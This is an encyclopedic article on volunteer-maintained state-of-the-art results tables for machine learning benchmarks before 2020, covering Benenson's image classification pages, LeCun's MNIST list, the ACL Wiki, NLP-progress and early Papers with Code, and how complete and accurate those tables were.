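# Crowdsourced state-of-the-art tables for machine learning benchmarks before 2020

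## What a results table records and why volunteers kept them

Crowdsourced state-of-the-art tables are public lists of the scores that machine learning systems have reached on standard tests. Volunteers built most of them between 2007 and 2019, copying scores from research papers onto a web page, a wiki or a shared code repository. The best known were Rodrigo Benenson's page for image classification, the NLP-progress repository for language tasks and the early leaderboards of the website Papers with Code. Researchers consulted the tables to find the result they had to beat. By 2017 people were also using them to measure how fast the field was improving, which requires the older scores to be accurate as well as the top one.

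### Reading one row

A benchmark consists of a fixed dataset, a task and a metric (a rule for turning a system's answers into a score), which researchers use to score different systems. CIFAR-10 is a typical example. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. The task is to name each image's class. The system learns from a training set of 50,000 labelled images, and the other 10,000 form the test set. Researchers are supposed to keep the test set apart until the system is finished, because a system could score perfectly on images it had merely memorised.

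The row below is fictitious. Its layout roughly follows the tables in Benenson's *Classification datasets results*, and it would appear under the heading "CIFAR-10, accuracy %".

| Result | Method | Paper | Venue and year | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.1% | LarchNet | "Larch Networks for Small Images" | ICML 2014 | With data augmentation |

The result is an accuracy, which Thoma defines in *State of the Art in ML* as the number of test items a system gets right divided by the number of items in the test set. LarchNet therefore labelled 9,310 images correctly and 690 wrongly. Many tables instead print the error, which is one minus the accuracy, so the lowest number is best. Others print top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the system's k best guesses.

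A single percentage doesn't show how much of a result is due to luck. If the test images are a random sample of such pictures, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.25 percentage points for LarchNet, so a rival at 93.3% may be no better. An exact comparison would require both systems' answers for each image, but a results table has only the totals. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits that also has 10,000 test images, the two lowest errors on Benenson's page are 0.21% and 0.23%, a difference of two images. Chance also affects training, and the same method can score slightly better or worse on a second run. Most of Benenson's entries for another benchmark, STL-10, include a margin of error, but none of the CIFAR-10 entries do.

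A reader learns from the method and paper columns whose idea it was and where to find the particulars, but not whether the number belongs to one trained model or to several that vote. The details column matters most here, and it is the easiest for contributors to leave blank. Data augmentation, for example, means adding altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored ones. Krizhevsky gives baseline neural network errors of 18% without augmentation and 11% with it. If an entry's details column is empty, a reader can't tell whether augmentation was used, and the seven-point difference is larger than the gap between most neighbouring entries.

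The venue, here a machine learning conference, shows when the paper was published. The experiment may be a year older than the paper, and a draft may have circulated in between, so the publication year is a rough guide to when the score was first reached.

LarchNet is the state of the art on CIFAR-10 if no earlier entry is higher. "State of the art" means the best result reported on the benchmark up to that date, but the table's top row is only the best result that someone entered.

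### Three ways of collecting scores

The people who made a dataset can keep the list of results themselves. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, offer the digits for download along with several dozen results, from a simple linear classifier with 12% error to a committee of 35 neural networks with 0.23%. Because they know the data, they include a column for preprocessing. Straightening slanted digits, for example, cut the error of one plain method from 5.0% to 2.4%. But the download includes the test labels, so research groups calculate their own error rates, and LeCun and colleagues describe no procedure for checking them. They call the list "a few examples". Several entries cite no paper (one reads "Hinton, unpublished, 2005"), and the newest dates from 2012.

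When a benchmark uses a submission server, researchers do not score their own systems. The organisers of the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, kept the test labels secret. As Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, entrants first received labelled images and the scoring software. The organisers then released the test images without labels, the entrants ran their systems on them and sent in the outputs, and the server computed the scores. Each method could be entered only once. The organisers explain on *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage* that they limit submissions to stop people from using the server for tuning, which means adjusting a system until its test score goes up. When test labels are public, only researchers' self-restraint prevents such tuning.

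The server checks little beyond the score. It receives only outputs, so the organisers have to trust entrants' accounts of how they trained their systems. PASCAL ran separate competitions for systems that used only its own training images and systems that used any others. An entry on a server also doesn't need a paper. NLP-progress carries a warning that entries on the public leaderboards of MultiNLI, a benchmark in judging whether one sentence follows from another, "do not correspond to published models". Keeping the test set secret also makes a benchmark less convenient to use. In *Who is the best at X*, Benenson remarks that researchers commonly used the 2007 edition of PASCAL because its test set was public.

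On a volunteer list, somebody reads a paper, copies its score into a row and perhaps adds a note, but nobody reruns the system. The score's accuracy depends on the paper's own experiment, whatever scrutiny the reviewers gave it and the care of the person copying. Benenson wrote that he had checked every entry once and might have made mistakes. Such a check can catch a misread number, but not a result that was wrong in the paper or came from tuning on the test set.

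In practice the three ways overlapped. Krizhevsky put a few baseline results on the CIFAR-10 page and linked to Benenson's list for the rest, so a volunteer's table became the closest thing the benchmark had to an official record. The reverse happened with SNLI, another language benchmark, where NLP-progress left the results to the dataset's own website.

### Why volunteers stepped in

Most benchmarks had neither a server nor an up-to-date list of results, and their results were scattered across thousands of papers. In *Finding State of the art results for a problem*, a beginner told the fast.ai forum that they had tried to classify a well-known set of Reuters news articles but could not find the best known score. Without it, the beginner could not tell whether their own result was good or whether the problem was already solved. Thoma adds that a newcomer may not even know which datasets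 matter.

Established researchers had a different problem, which was weak baselines. A baseline is the existing method against which a paper compares its own, and a weak one makes almost any new method look like an advance. Benenson started his page because he was frustrated by papers that "omit the best performing methods". In *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, Ruder describes ten papers submitted to ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All ten proposed language models, which predict the next word, and tested them on the same collection of text, the Penn Treebank. The metric was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts. The best baseline score should have been about the same in every paper, but it varied dramatically. Ruder hoped that a public table would make comparisons with weak baselines, even accidental ones, harder to justify. A reviewer can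 check a paper's baseline against a table in a minute, whereas searching the literature for a better one might take days.

### The main lists up to the end of 2019

- By June 2007 the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics had state-of-the-art pages for language tasks. ACL Wiki's *All public logs* has an editor renaming one of them on 16 June.
- By the middle of the 2010s Benenson was collecting image results on a page inspired by a blog of Hao Wooi Lim's. The newest classification entries are from 2016.
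- On 6 August 2015 a user named syhw opened a speech recognition list, wer_are_we, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *wer_are_we*.
- On 6 February 2017 Thoma published a one-person list with a single best score for each dataset. Several of its rows still have no score.
- In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, launched a project to measure AI progress, which Eckersley, in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, announced as a pilot.
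- In November 2017 the general list by RedditSota appeared on GitHub, a date given by Star History (2026).
- On 22 June 2018 Ruder (2018), in *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing*, opened the repository that became NLP-progress.
- In January 2019 *Tracking the States-of-the-Art for Deep Learning Tasks* (2019) announced another GitHub list, Deep Learning SotA, with one fixed format for every entry.
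- By February 2019 Papers with Code was offering evaluation tables alongside papers and code, as KDnuggets' *State of the art in AI and Machine Learning* (2019) reported.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's project, unlike the others, was meant to inform policy. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI society would have to deal with first, and found no good single source for the state of the art. Its staff took data from blogs, review articles and existing lists, and used research papers to fill the gaps. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser name Benenson's page among the collections they merged. Any errors on that page could therefore have been carried into a dataset about progress in AI as a whole.

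The speech list *WER are we* shows how a careful keeper can use a notes column to record what the scores alone leave out. It is named after the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The list covers the standard collections of read and telephone speech. Its keeper credits Benenson's page as the inspiration and invites corrections from readers. Several tables open with a warning that systems may have trained on more data than the benchmark supplies. For example, Deep Speech, a 2014 system, is listed with an error rate of 12.6% on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, with a note that the rate was 25.9% when the system trained on Switchboard alone. According to another note, the scoring script for a record-low 2019 score in recognising individual speech sounds had deleted the silences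 from both transcripts before comparing them.

RedditSota aimed far wider, seeking the best results "for all machine learning problems and all datasets", in the words of the appeal that Badrinath forwarded to a research mailing list. The appeal asked readers of Reddit's machine learning forum to send in the problem type, paper, dataset, metric, source code and year. By its update of 20 February 2019, *State-of-the-art result for all Machine Learning Problems* covered tasks from translation to Go, most with only a few entries, and its keeper was still advertising for collaborators. Its only MNIST entry under supervised learning was an error of 0.25% from 2017, but Benenson and Thoma both listed 0.21% from 2013. The table had no column for training data, although its top entry for language modelling, OpenAI's GPT-2, had trained on a huge collection of web pages and the systems below it on the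 benchmark's own text.

Wide scope and open editing also made the tables inconsistent. *Tracking the States-of-the-Art for Deep Learning Tasks* criticizes RedditSota for having no uniform format and a rival website, StateOfTheArt.ai, for listing ImageNet, the main benchmark for image classification, under two names. StateOfTheArt.ai's speech table had one column headed "Word Error Rate" and another headed "WER". Results split this way aren't ranked together, so the best score under one name may not be the best overall.

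By 2019 some researchers were trying to automate the copying of results from papers into tables. Stojnic, in *Automatic SOTA (state-of-the-art) extraction*, released a tool that gathered freely licensed public tables into one collection, and planned to extract results directly from papers later. Hou and colleagues, in *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores for Scientific Leaderboards* (2019), built a system that extracted results from language papers and called it a first step. Until such systems worked well, the results that reached the tables depended on which papers people happened to read.

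Anyone who uses these tables to study the history of the field therefore has to consider their completeness, accuracy and selection bias. Completeness is the share of eligible published results that a table contains. An entry can misreport a paper's score, or report it correctly but still mislead because the score comes from different data or rules than the others in the table. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the results that reach a table and all the results that researchers obtained.

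## Volunteer results pages for image classification

Rodrigo Benenson's site "Are we there yet?" showed, under each benchmark's name, a question such as "who is the best in MNIST?" and a table of published scores. The site also covered object detection, human pose estimation and the labelling of image regions, but its classification tables were the fullest. MNIST's creators also kept an official list, so MNIST shows how a volunteer's table differed from a dataset owner's.

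### What Benenson collected

*Classification datasets results* has 165 entries on five benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, STL-10 has larger images, and SVHN contains digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View.

| Benchmark | Entries | Years | Entries from 2015 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 2002–2016 | 17 | 0.21% error |
| CIFAR-10 | 49 | 2011–2016 | 24 | 96.53% accuracy |
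| CIFAR-100 | 31 | 2012–2016 | 18 | 75.72% accuracy |
| STL-10 | 18 | 2011–2015 | 4 | 74.33% accuracy |
| SVHN | 17 | 2011–2016 | 8 | 1.69% error |

Two of the entries are human scores. One person classified 400 CIFAR-10 images, giving a rough estimate of 94% accuracy, and the SVHN table includes an estimated human error of 2%. Of the other entries, 71 are from 2015, so the tables have many more results from the end of the period they cover than from the beginning.

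The main omission is ImageNet, for which Benenson gave only a heading and a link to someone else's results page. The paper describing the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and made deep learning famous therefore appears only for its 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in the lower half of that table.

Each row is laid out like the LarchNet example, but with the paper's title in place of the method's name. No row gives a date more precise than the year. Eckersley and Nasser needed full dates when they merged the tables into their dataset in 2017, and 24 of their 50 MNIST results are dated 1 July, presumably as a placeholder.

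A link below every table led to a form for reporting errors and missing results. In *Who is the best at X*, Benenson invites both old and new results and thanks "dozens of contributors". He was the only editor, since he checked each entry himself.

Benenson probably began collecting results around early 2013. The tables give no start date, but *databases for AI* reproduces what appears to be the data file behind them. After an opening run of MNIST results, the file isn't sorted by benchmark, score or year, so the records are probably in the order Benenson added them. The first 31 all give a publication year of 2012 or earlier, though one links to a preprint from February 2013. The next is a 2013 conference paper.

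The classification tables most likely stopped growing in early 2016. Only two of the listed papers are dated 2016, and both had circulated as preprints in the autumn of 2015. The newest paper, on residual networks (very deep networks with shortcuts between layers), came out in December 2015. One entry describes a system that used such a network, so Benenson must have added that entry after the paper came out.

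### What the notes disclosed

*deep learning数据集 net 精度*, a repost on a Chinese programming blog, preserves the text of the notes, which are most informative about data augmentation. For CIFAR-10, 21 of the 48 machine results have a note on whether the researchers used augmentation. Twelve of those give scores both with and without it, and the difference ranges from 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points, though in one case the researchers also enlarged the network.

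Contributors flagged outside training data less often, perhaps because fewer researchers used it. They noted that one system had learned its visual features from ImageNet before it was tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On STL-10, a system that scored 70.1% had also trained on CIFAR-10 images. Another STL-10 paper has two rows, one at 61% for a system that also learned from unrelated video and one at 56.5% for the same approach without the video. Separate rows are the clearest way to report such results because each score is listed with its own conditions.

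Notes on some entries show that their rank depends on how many times the network was run on each test image. Fractional max-pooling has the top CIFAR-10 score, 96.53%, which it reached by combining the answers from 100 runs per image, each with different random choices. With a single run it reached 95.5%, just below the next entry's 95.59%. On CIFAR-100 it is third with twelve runs and would be tenth with one.

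The notes are weakest on ensembles, which combine the answers of several separately trained networks. Seven notes specify a single model or network, but none identifies an entry as an ensemble, although some entries were. According to three other notes, *Training Very Deep Networks* picked its best result by looking at the test set. Few tables of the time recorded this kind of selection. It made little difference here, since the chosen network scored 92.40% on CIFAR-10 and the average was 92.31%.

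### LeCun's MNIST table

*The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists 69 results, 28 of them from one 1998 paper by LeCun and others. The table arranges the results in seven groups rather than in order of score: linear classifiers, nearest neighbours, boosted stumps, other non-linear classifiers, support vector machines, neural networks and convolutional networks.

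Grouping results by approach shows how much a single approach has improved. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new digit by finding the most similar digits in the training set. The simplest version misclassifies 5.0% of digits, but a 2007 version that allows for bent and stretched strokes misclassifies 0.52%. That is slightly better than the best support vector machine (0.56%), which learns in a far more sophisticated way. On Benenson's page, these results would be scattered through a list of 50 paper titles.

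The preprocessing column lets a reader follow how Kenneth Wilder's nearest-neighbour results improved as he added preprocessing. The error was 2.83% on raw images. Straightening, denoising and blurring the digits reduced it to 1.73%, also allowing a shift of one pixel reduced it to 1.33%, and allowing two pixels reduced it to 1.22%. LeCun and colleagues also ask researchers to report whether they centred each digit by its outline or by its centre of mass, a choice that is easy to overlook.

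The preprocessing column can mislead readers, however, because it leaves out augmentation, which appears in square brackets after the classifier's name. A 2003 convolutional network with an error of 0.4% is listed with "none" under preprocessing, although it was trained on elastically distorted digits. Some differences remain unexplained even with careful labels. For example, two rows for the same nearest-neighbour method with no preprocessing have errors of 5.0% and 3.09%.

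Later results went into the existing groups, beside the old ones. A 2010 printout of LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database* already has this format. At least four rows cite papers from 2011 and 2012, so they are newer than the printout. The page has no form for submitting results and no rule for which ones qualify.

### The leading MNIST results compared

The table below shows the seven lowest errors on each list. The order in the right-hand column is by error, ignoring the groups.

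| Place | *Classification datasets results* | LeCun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21%, DropConnect (2013) | 0.23%, committee of 35 convolutional networks (2012) |
| 2 | 0.23%, multi-column deep neural networks (2012) | 0.27%, committee of 7 convolutional networks (2011) |
| 3 | 0.23%, APAC (2015) | 0.35%, six-layer neural network (2010) |
| 4 | 0.24%, batch-normalized maxout network in network (2015) | 0.35%, large convolutional network (2011) |
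| 5 | 0.29%, generalized pooling functions (2016) | 0.39%, committee of 25 neural networks (2011) |
| 6 | 0.31%, recurrent convolutional network (2015) | 0.39%, convolutional network with unsupervised pretraining (2006) |
| 7 | 0.31%, normalisation layers (2015) | 0.40%, convolutional network with elastic distortions (2003) |

Only one result is in both columns. Benenson's second entry and LeCun's first are the same 2012 paper. LeCun's row describes a vote among 35 networks, training on distorted digits, and normalisation of the digits' width. Benenson's top three entries, including this one, have no notes, so the top of his table gives readers the least information about how the scores were obtained.

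The lists differ mostly because six of Benenson's seven leaders are newer than anything on LeCun's list. But the lists also differ in the years they both cover. Benenson's lacks all three of the 2011 results in the right-hand column, and its only MNIST entry from that year has an error of 0.69%. The missing 2011 result of 0.27% would have ranked fifth on his list. Without it, the record appears to fall directly from 0.35% in 2010 to 0.23% in 2012.

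Benenson usually gave a paper one row, whereas LeCun and colleagues often gave it several. The 2003 paper in seventh place on the right has six rows in LeCun's list, for different networks and distortions, with errors from 1.6% down to 0.4%. Benenson lists only the 0.4% result. Using one row per paper keeps a ranking short, but someone has to pick the right result. For the 2007 work on bent and stretched digits, Benenson lists 0.54%, although LeCun's list also has 0.52% from the same paper.

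Agreement between the lists is weak evidence that the numbers are right. Benenson's notes on the older MNIST papers repeat LeCun's wording almost exactly, including abbreviations such as "deg-9 poly, 2-pixel jittered". Whoever entered them probably copied from LeCun's table and would have copied any mistakes in it too.

The highest error in Benenson's table is 14.53%, from a 2015 paper on deep networks. The simplest linear classifier on LeCun's list has a lower error, 12.0%. The 14.53% figure is either wrong or from a different kind of test. Eckersley and Nasser left it out of their version.

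### One maintainer

The site had a consistent format because it had one editor, but small mistakes remained unless Benenson noticed them. The data file in *databases for AI* includes an MNIST result of 0.38% error that is missing from the published table. Its record has a stray space after "MNIST", which probably led the software to treat it as another benchmark. The note on the MNIST system with ImageNet features lists CIFAR-10 as the training data for the final stage, evidently a leftover from that system's CIFAR-10 entry.

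In at least one case, such a slip hid the best score. *Detection datasets results* lists a single result for the last edition of the PASCAL object detection contest, a mean average precision of 40.6 points (higher is better). The data file also contains the 2012 winner, at 40.86, but under "Pascal VOC 2011/2012" instead of "Pascal VOC 2011". The detection tables also differ in order. Some list the best result first, but the table for the 2007 contest lists the worst first, so a reader who looked only at the top row would take 22.7 points for the state of the art when the best result was 43.7.

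Updates were also uneven. The newest detection results are from 2014, about two years older than the newest classification results. For ImageNet and six detection benchmarks, Benenson relied on outside pages, which saved him much copying. According to slides by ImageNet (2017), ImageNet's contest drew 172 entries in 2016 alone, more than he had collected for all five classification benchmarks.

No one took over when the additions stopped. The form and the promise to show "the current state of the art" stayed on the site, and people kept using the tables. Thoma, whose list includes a result from 2018, still pointed readers to the site. Visitors could tell that the leading results might be out of date only from the years in the venue column.

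### Results after the last update

Eckersley and Nasser kept all 48 of Benenson's machine results for CIFAR-10 and added seven from May 2016 to July 2017. The additions included a residual network with 1,001 layers, which scored 95.38%, and a network from neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network, which scored 96.35%. Benenson's leader, fractional max-pooling, stayed on top with 96.53%. That score came from 100 runs per image, and the method's single-run score of 95.5% would have put it behind the network from architecture search.

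Progress was clearer on other benchmarks. The 1,001-layer network raised the best CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.72% to 77.29%, and a system that also learned from unlabelled pictures raised the best STL-10 accuracy from 74.33% to 77.79%. On ImageNet, the winning error rate, with five guesses allowed per image, fell from 3.6% in 2015 to 3.0% in 2016 and 2.3% in 2017.

The MNIST record lasted longer. The lowest error on a later leaderboard, *Image Classification on MNIST*, is 0.13%, from a January 2020 paper. That is 13 wrong digits out of 10,000, compared with 21 for the 2013 system at the top of Benenson's table. In ImageNet classification, the methods changed. Byerly, Kalganova and Ott reviewed the 40 highest accuracies on Papers with Code in *The Current State of the Art in Deep Learning for Image Classification*. A large share came from transformers, a type of network first developed for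 translation, which do not appear in Benenson's tables.

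## Results lists for language tasks: the ACL Wiki and NLP-progress

Benenson by himself checked every result on the image classification page. Many people shared that work on the two main lists for language tasks. The wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society, let any registered user change a table directly. NLP-progress, which Sebastian Ruder started in 2018, let anyone propose a change, but each change needed approval before publication.

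### The ACL Wiki's results pages

The wiki opened in October 2006. Its launch notice, *A WIKI FOR COMPUTATIONAL LINGUISTICS*, explains that Wikipedia's articles have to suit general readers and that specialists needed a site of their own. The results pages date from 16 June 2007. According to the edit log in ACL Wiki's *User contributions for Yoavg*, one user created the main "State of the art" page that afternoon, then a table for part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on) and a blank template for further tables. That evening the same user set up pages for nine more tasks in about five minutes.

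Filling them took longer. ACL Wiki's *State of the art* aims to collect the "k-best" results for each task, meaning those of several leading systems, and invites researchers to display their own. Of the 24 tasks on the page, 12 are still marked as stubs, and speech recognition has only a request for an article. Seven of the nine pages from that first evening are among the stubs. They include dependency parsing and sentiment analysis, which were busy research areas, so an empty table on the wiki doesn't mean that nobody was publishing results.

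The wiki also lacked results that people were discussing elsewhere. In July 2007 a member of a linguistics mailing list asked for the state of the art in sentence boundary detection (finding where sentences end). Rafalovitch (2007), in *Sentence boundary detection*, asked people to add the answers to the new wiki page so the next person could find them. The wiki still doesn't list the task.

Editors of the ACL Wiki needed an account, and its policies required them to cite their sources. Edits appeared as soon as they were saved, so catching mistakes was up to later readers.

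The fullest table, ACL Wiki's *POS Tagging (State of the art)*, has 19 rows for English, from a 2000 system at 96.46% accuracy to a 2018 system at 97.85%. Each row gives the system's name, a short description, the main publication, the software and its licence, and whether the system learned from extra text. The table lists one score for all words and another for words not in the training data, though 11 rows lack the second.

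This table is more useful for comparisons than most of Benenson's because it specifies which sections of the *Wall Street Journal* collection are for training, development and testing, and notes that early papers divided the text differently. Its editors also sometimes replaced a paper's own score with a more comparable one. The 2000 paper reports 96.7% from repeated tests on different parts of the collection, but the table uses 96.46%, which other researchers obtained with the same system on the standard test sections.

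The ACL Wiki's part-of-speech tagging table lists a 2015 paper by Huang and others at 97.55%, the highest score for a system without extra data. The next highest is 97.36%. A reader complained on the separate discussion page, *Talk:POS Tagging (State of the art)*, that the paper had apparently used different sections, and that its result was therefore not comparable with the rest. The row is still in the table without a footnote, so someone who copied only the table would miss the objection.

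How soon a result reached the wiki depended on who noticed it. One user added a 2011 tagger in December 2012, according to ACL Wiki's *User contributions for Tfmorris*. Researchers could also update the table themselves. Christopher Manning, whose 2011 paper accounts for two of the rows, edited the page in September 2011, according to ACL Wiki's *User contributions for ChristopherManning*.

Other tables order their rows differently. ACL Wiki's *SemEval-2012 Task 2 (State of the art)* covers judging how similar the relations between pairs of words are. Its table starts with the worst system, which scored below a random baseline. The tagging table runs roughly from worst to best, but its last five rows are in order of year, probably because editors added them at the bottom.

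Activity on the wiki slowed as the field sped up. Peter Turney, one of the wiki's founders, reported on it to the ACL each year. In *2010Q3 Reports*, Turney (2010) described the yearly number of edits as constant. In *2013Q3 Reports*, Turney (2013) described it as falling and attributed this to the content "stabilizing". Pages on journals or software may have stabilized, but a results table needs new rows for as long as people publish. Turney (2014), in *2014Q3 Reports*, recorded about two edits and about 3,000 page views a day for the entire wiki.

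### Ruder's reasons for a new list

In *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, Ruder complained that nobody maintained the wiki's results page and that contributing was "not straightforward". The first complaint was slightly overstated, since the tagging table has a row from 2018. Among the other resources, EFF's project and the AI Index, an annual report on the field, covered only a few language tasks. The LRE Map, a catalogue of language datasets, did not let users sort them by task or popularity. SemEval, a yearly series of contests, mostly produced new datasets that few people had studied.

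Ruder mainly wanted to help people who were new to the field or moving from tutorials to research. A single list might also make it easier to see where researchers had made little progress on a task, something individual papers rarely show.

An early copy of the repository on GitHub covers 22 tasks, including parsing, translation, summarization and dialogue, and has a wish list of missing ones. Ecosyste.ms' *nlp-progress* shows that the English section had 39 tasks by 2025. The total at the end of 2019 was between the two, since Ruder was still announcing new tasks that winter.

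### Rules and pull requests

Ruder preferred results from published papers, to "minimize noise" and keep the work manageable, but allowed exceptions for "influential preprints". The rules don't define "influential", so whoever reviewed the entry had to decide. A new dataset qualified only if at least one published paper had used it besides the one that introduced it. This kept out benchmarks that nobody else had used, but it also delayed the listing of new ones. If a benchmark already had a well-kept public leaderboard, NLP-progress linked to that leaderboard instead of providing a table, so anyone gathering data from the repository has to collect those results elsewhere.

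Contributors used pull requests, GitHub's system for proposing changes to someone else's files. The instructions that Ruder provided in 2020 need no programming:

1. Open the file for the task and click the edit button.
2. Add a row in the same format as the others, keeping the best result on top.
3. Preview the page to check that the table still displays properly.
4. Name the change, describe it if necessary, and submit it as a pull request.

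A repository maintainer then accepts the change, asks for corrections or rejects it. A proposal for a new dataset also required a description, the evaluation metric, an annotated example and at least two results, one of them the state of the art. At first, contributors had to name the venue where the paper appeared, but the 2020 instructions no longer mention this.

Ease of editing sometimes conflicted with ease of analysis. In October 2018 an editor converted the remaining YAML tables, which programs could read reliably, to ordinary text tables to simplify contributions. A change in January 2019 added a program that turned the text tables back into structured data, which sites such as Papers with Code could import more easily.

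### The Penn Treebank table

The table for language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, for example, grew from five rows in an early copy (GitHub's *Language modeling*) to 19 in the latest version (NLP-progress' *Language modeling*). The latest version also has new columns for model size and code links. Of the 14 added rows, one comes from a paper already in the table and 13 come from the ten papers below.

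| Paper | Year | Rows | Best test perplexity | Commits by an author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAGE | 2018 | 1 | 46.54 | 1 |
| Direct Output Connection | 2018 | 2 | 47.17 | 4 |
| Transformer-XL | 2018 | 1 | 54.52 | none found |
| Fraternal dropout | 2018 | 1 | 56.8 | none found |
| Adversarial training | 2019 | 1 | 46.01 | 2 |
| Partial shuffling | 2019 | 1 | 52.00 | 1 |
| Trellis Networks | 2019 | 1 | 54.19 | 1 |
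| Data overlapping | 2019 | 1 | 54.33 | 3 |
| Mogrifier LSTM | 2019 | 2 | 44.8 | 3, shared with the next row |
| Circling Back to Recurrent Models | 2022 | 2 | 42.9 | see above |

The last column comes from matching the papers' authors to the contributors listed in Ecosyste.ms' *nlp-progress*. A commit is a saved change to the repository. The match for FRAGE relies on a username, "di-he", which presumably belongs to its second author, Di He. Eight of the ten papers have an author who edited NLP-progress. The counts don't show which files these people changed, but the most likely explanation is that most researchers added their own results. Authors know their own scores best and have more reason to enter them promptly than to enter a rival's.

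Contributors added some results before the papers were published. The row for partial shuffling is labeled "preprint" and the row for Transformer-XL is labeled "under review". Nobody updated either label, even though the table includes results from 2022. The table has no date column, so a reader can't tell from the page when any row was added.

Editors corrected some early entries. For example, the first version credited a model called AWD-LSTM-MoS with a perplexity of 54.44. The current table assigns that score to the model after "finetune", an extra round of training, and gives 55.97 for the model without it.

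Other mistakes remain in the latest table. It lists a combination of five Direct Output Connection models at 185 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), although one such model has 23 million. The single model used on another benchmark, WikiText-2, has 37 million, and five times that is 185 million, so someone probably copied the figure from the wrong benchmark.

The definition of the metric has also been wrong since the early copy. Both versions describe perplexity as "the average per-word log-probability (lower is better)". A better model has a higher average log-probability, so the definition contradicts the note in brackets. The correct formula is

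perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of words in the test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word after seeing the words before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The slip did not affect the scores, which came from the papers, but it stayed on a widely read page for years while dozens of people edited the repository. Contributors evidently paid more attention to new rows than to the text around them.

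The ranking also depends on whether a table includes results from dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps adapting to the test text as it reads. This lowered the perplexity of AWD-LSTM-MoS from 54.44 to 47.69. NLP-progress ranks these results with the others and is supposed to mark them with an asterisk, but four of the newer rows indicate dynamic evaluation only in the model's name. Sho Takase, who wrote the Direct Output Connection paper, kept a separate list, *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models*, that left such results out. It also went back further, to a 2012 model with a perplexity of 124.7. The oldest results in the NLP-progress table are from 2017 and are already below 60, so the table omits most of the decade's improvement.

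Two much lower scores from 2019 are also missing. OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word* lists GPT-2 at 35.76 and a system based on BERT, another large pretrained model, at 31.3. Both had learned from large amounts of outside text, so leaving them out makes the remaining scores easier to compare. But the contribution rules don't cover outside training data, and a reader can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

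### Who did the work

Ecosyste.ms lists 657 commits by 307 contributors up to 2025. A few people appear twice under different email addresses, so the true number of contributors is slightly lower. Ruder made 42 of the commits, about 6%, and the ten most active accounts together made 21%. 182 contributors made only one commit, as one would expect if most people added a single paper and then left.

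Approval was probably much more concentrated, since Ecosyste.ms lists Ruder as the only maintainer. RepositoryStats' *sebastianruder / NLP-progress* has a higher total, 805 commits, probably because it includes the merge commits GitHub records when someone accepts a pull request. If so, the count of 657 leaves out much of the maintainer's work.

An automated audit in August 2025 found approval for 29 of the 30 changes it examined, so the review step was followed in practice. It is harder to judge how thorough the reviews were. Ecosyste.ms indexed part of the record, covering 168 pull requests that averaged 1.5 comments each and 74 days to close. A few forgotten requests could account for much of that delay. Some entries were added quickly. The release notes for March 2020 announce a new record on WikiText-103, another language modelling benchmark, where the record belongs to a preprint from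 the same year.

GitHub numbers pull requests and reported problems in a single sequence, so the numbers give a rough idea of the pace. A change from mid-January 2019, less than seven months after the start, has number 186. One from early November 2019 has number 372, and one from early June 2020 has number 463. That is about 27 new requests or reports a month in the first period, 19 in the second and 13 in the third. Activity was highest at the start, when whole tasks were missing and contributors could fill obvious gaps.

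### Languages other than English

Both lists began with English. The tagging page on the ACL Wiki has a second table for French, with three rows compared with 19 in the English table. In the first weeks of NLP-progress, Ruder noted that every dataset was English except Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts in many languages, and suggested a separate section for other languages.

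Contributors added those sections one by one, including Portuguese in October 2019, Nepali in November and Bengali in April 2020. Ten languages besides English had sections by June 2020, so at most nine did at the end of 2019. Persian, Turkish, German and Arabic came later.

Coverage depended on who volunteered, so the size of a language's section is a poor guide to how much research exists on it. The Vietnamese section of NLP-progress lists seven tasks, including translation, word segmentation and parsing, and an account named "Vietnamese CoreNLP" was among the repository's five most active. Chinese has a far larger research community, but NLP-progress refers readers to a separate website for more Chinese results.

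Separate sections for other languages made results easier to find for people working on those languages. They also left English as the default, with a long list of tasks, while several other languages were added with a single dataset or task. A count of records across the whole repository would mostly measure progress in English.

### NLP-progress after 2019

In *NLP Progress, Restrospectives and look ahead, New NLP courses, Independent research initiatives*, Ruder (2020) announced in January that NLP-progress would have monthly releases gathering the most interesting additions. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of nlp-progress* lists only three releases, for January, February and March 2020. They report new records in summarization and coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person or thing), as well as reading comprehension datasets in four more languages.

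Additions continued without the releases, but at a slower rate. The Penn Treebank table gained only one paper from after 2019. The repository last changed in July 2024, and by 2025 nobody had accepted a pull request for a full year. More than 500 GitHub users still starred (bookmarked) the repository that year, bringing the total to nearly 23,000.

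## The early Papers with Code leaderboards

Papers with Code aimed to cover all of machine learning, unlike NLP-progress and Benenson's page. RedditSota had the same aim, but Papers with Code had a company's staff behind it. The site called its results tables leaderboards and filled some of them from older lists, including NLP-progress.

### From code links to leaderboards

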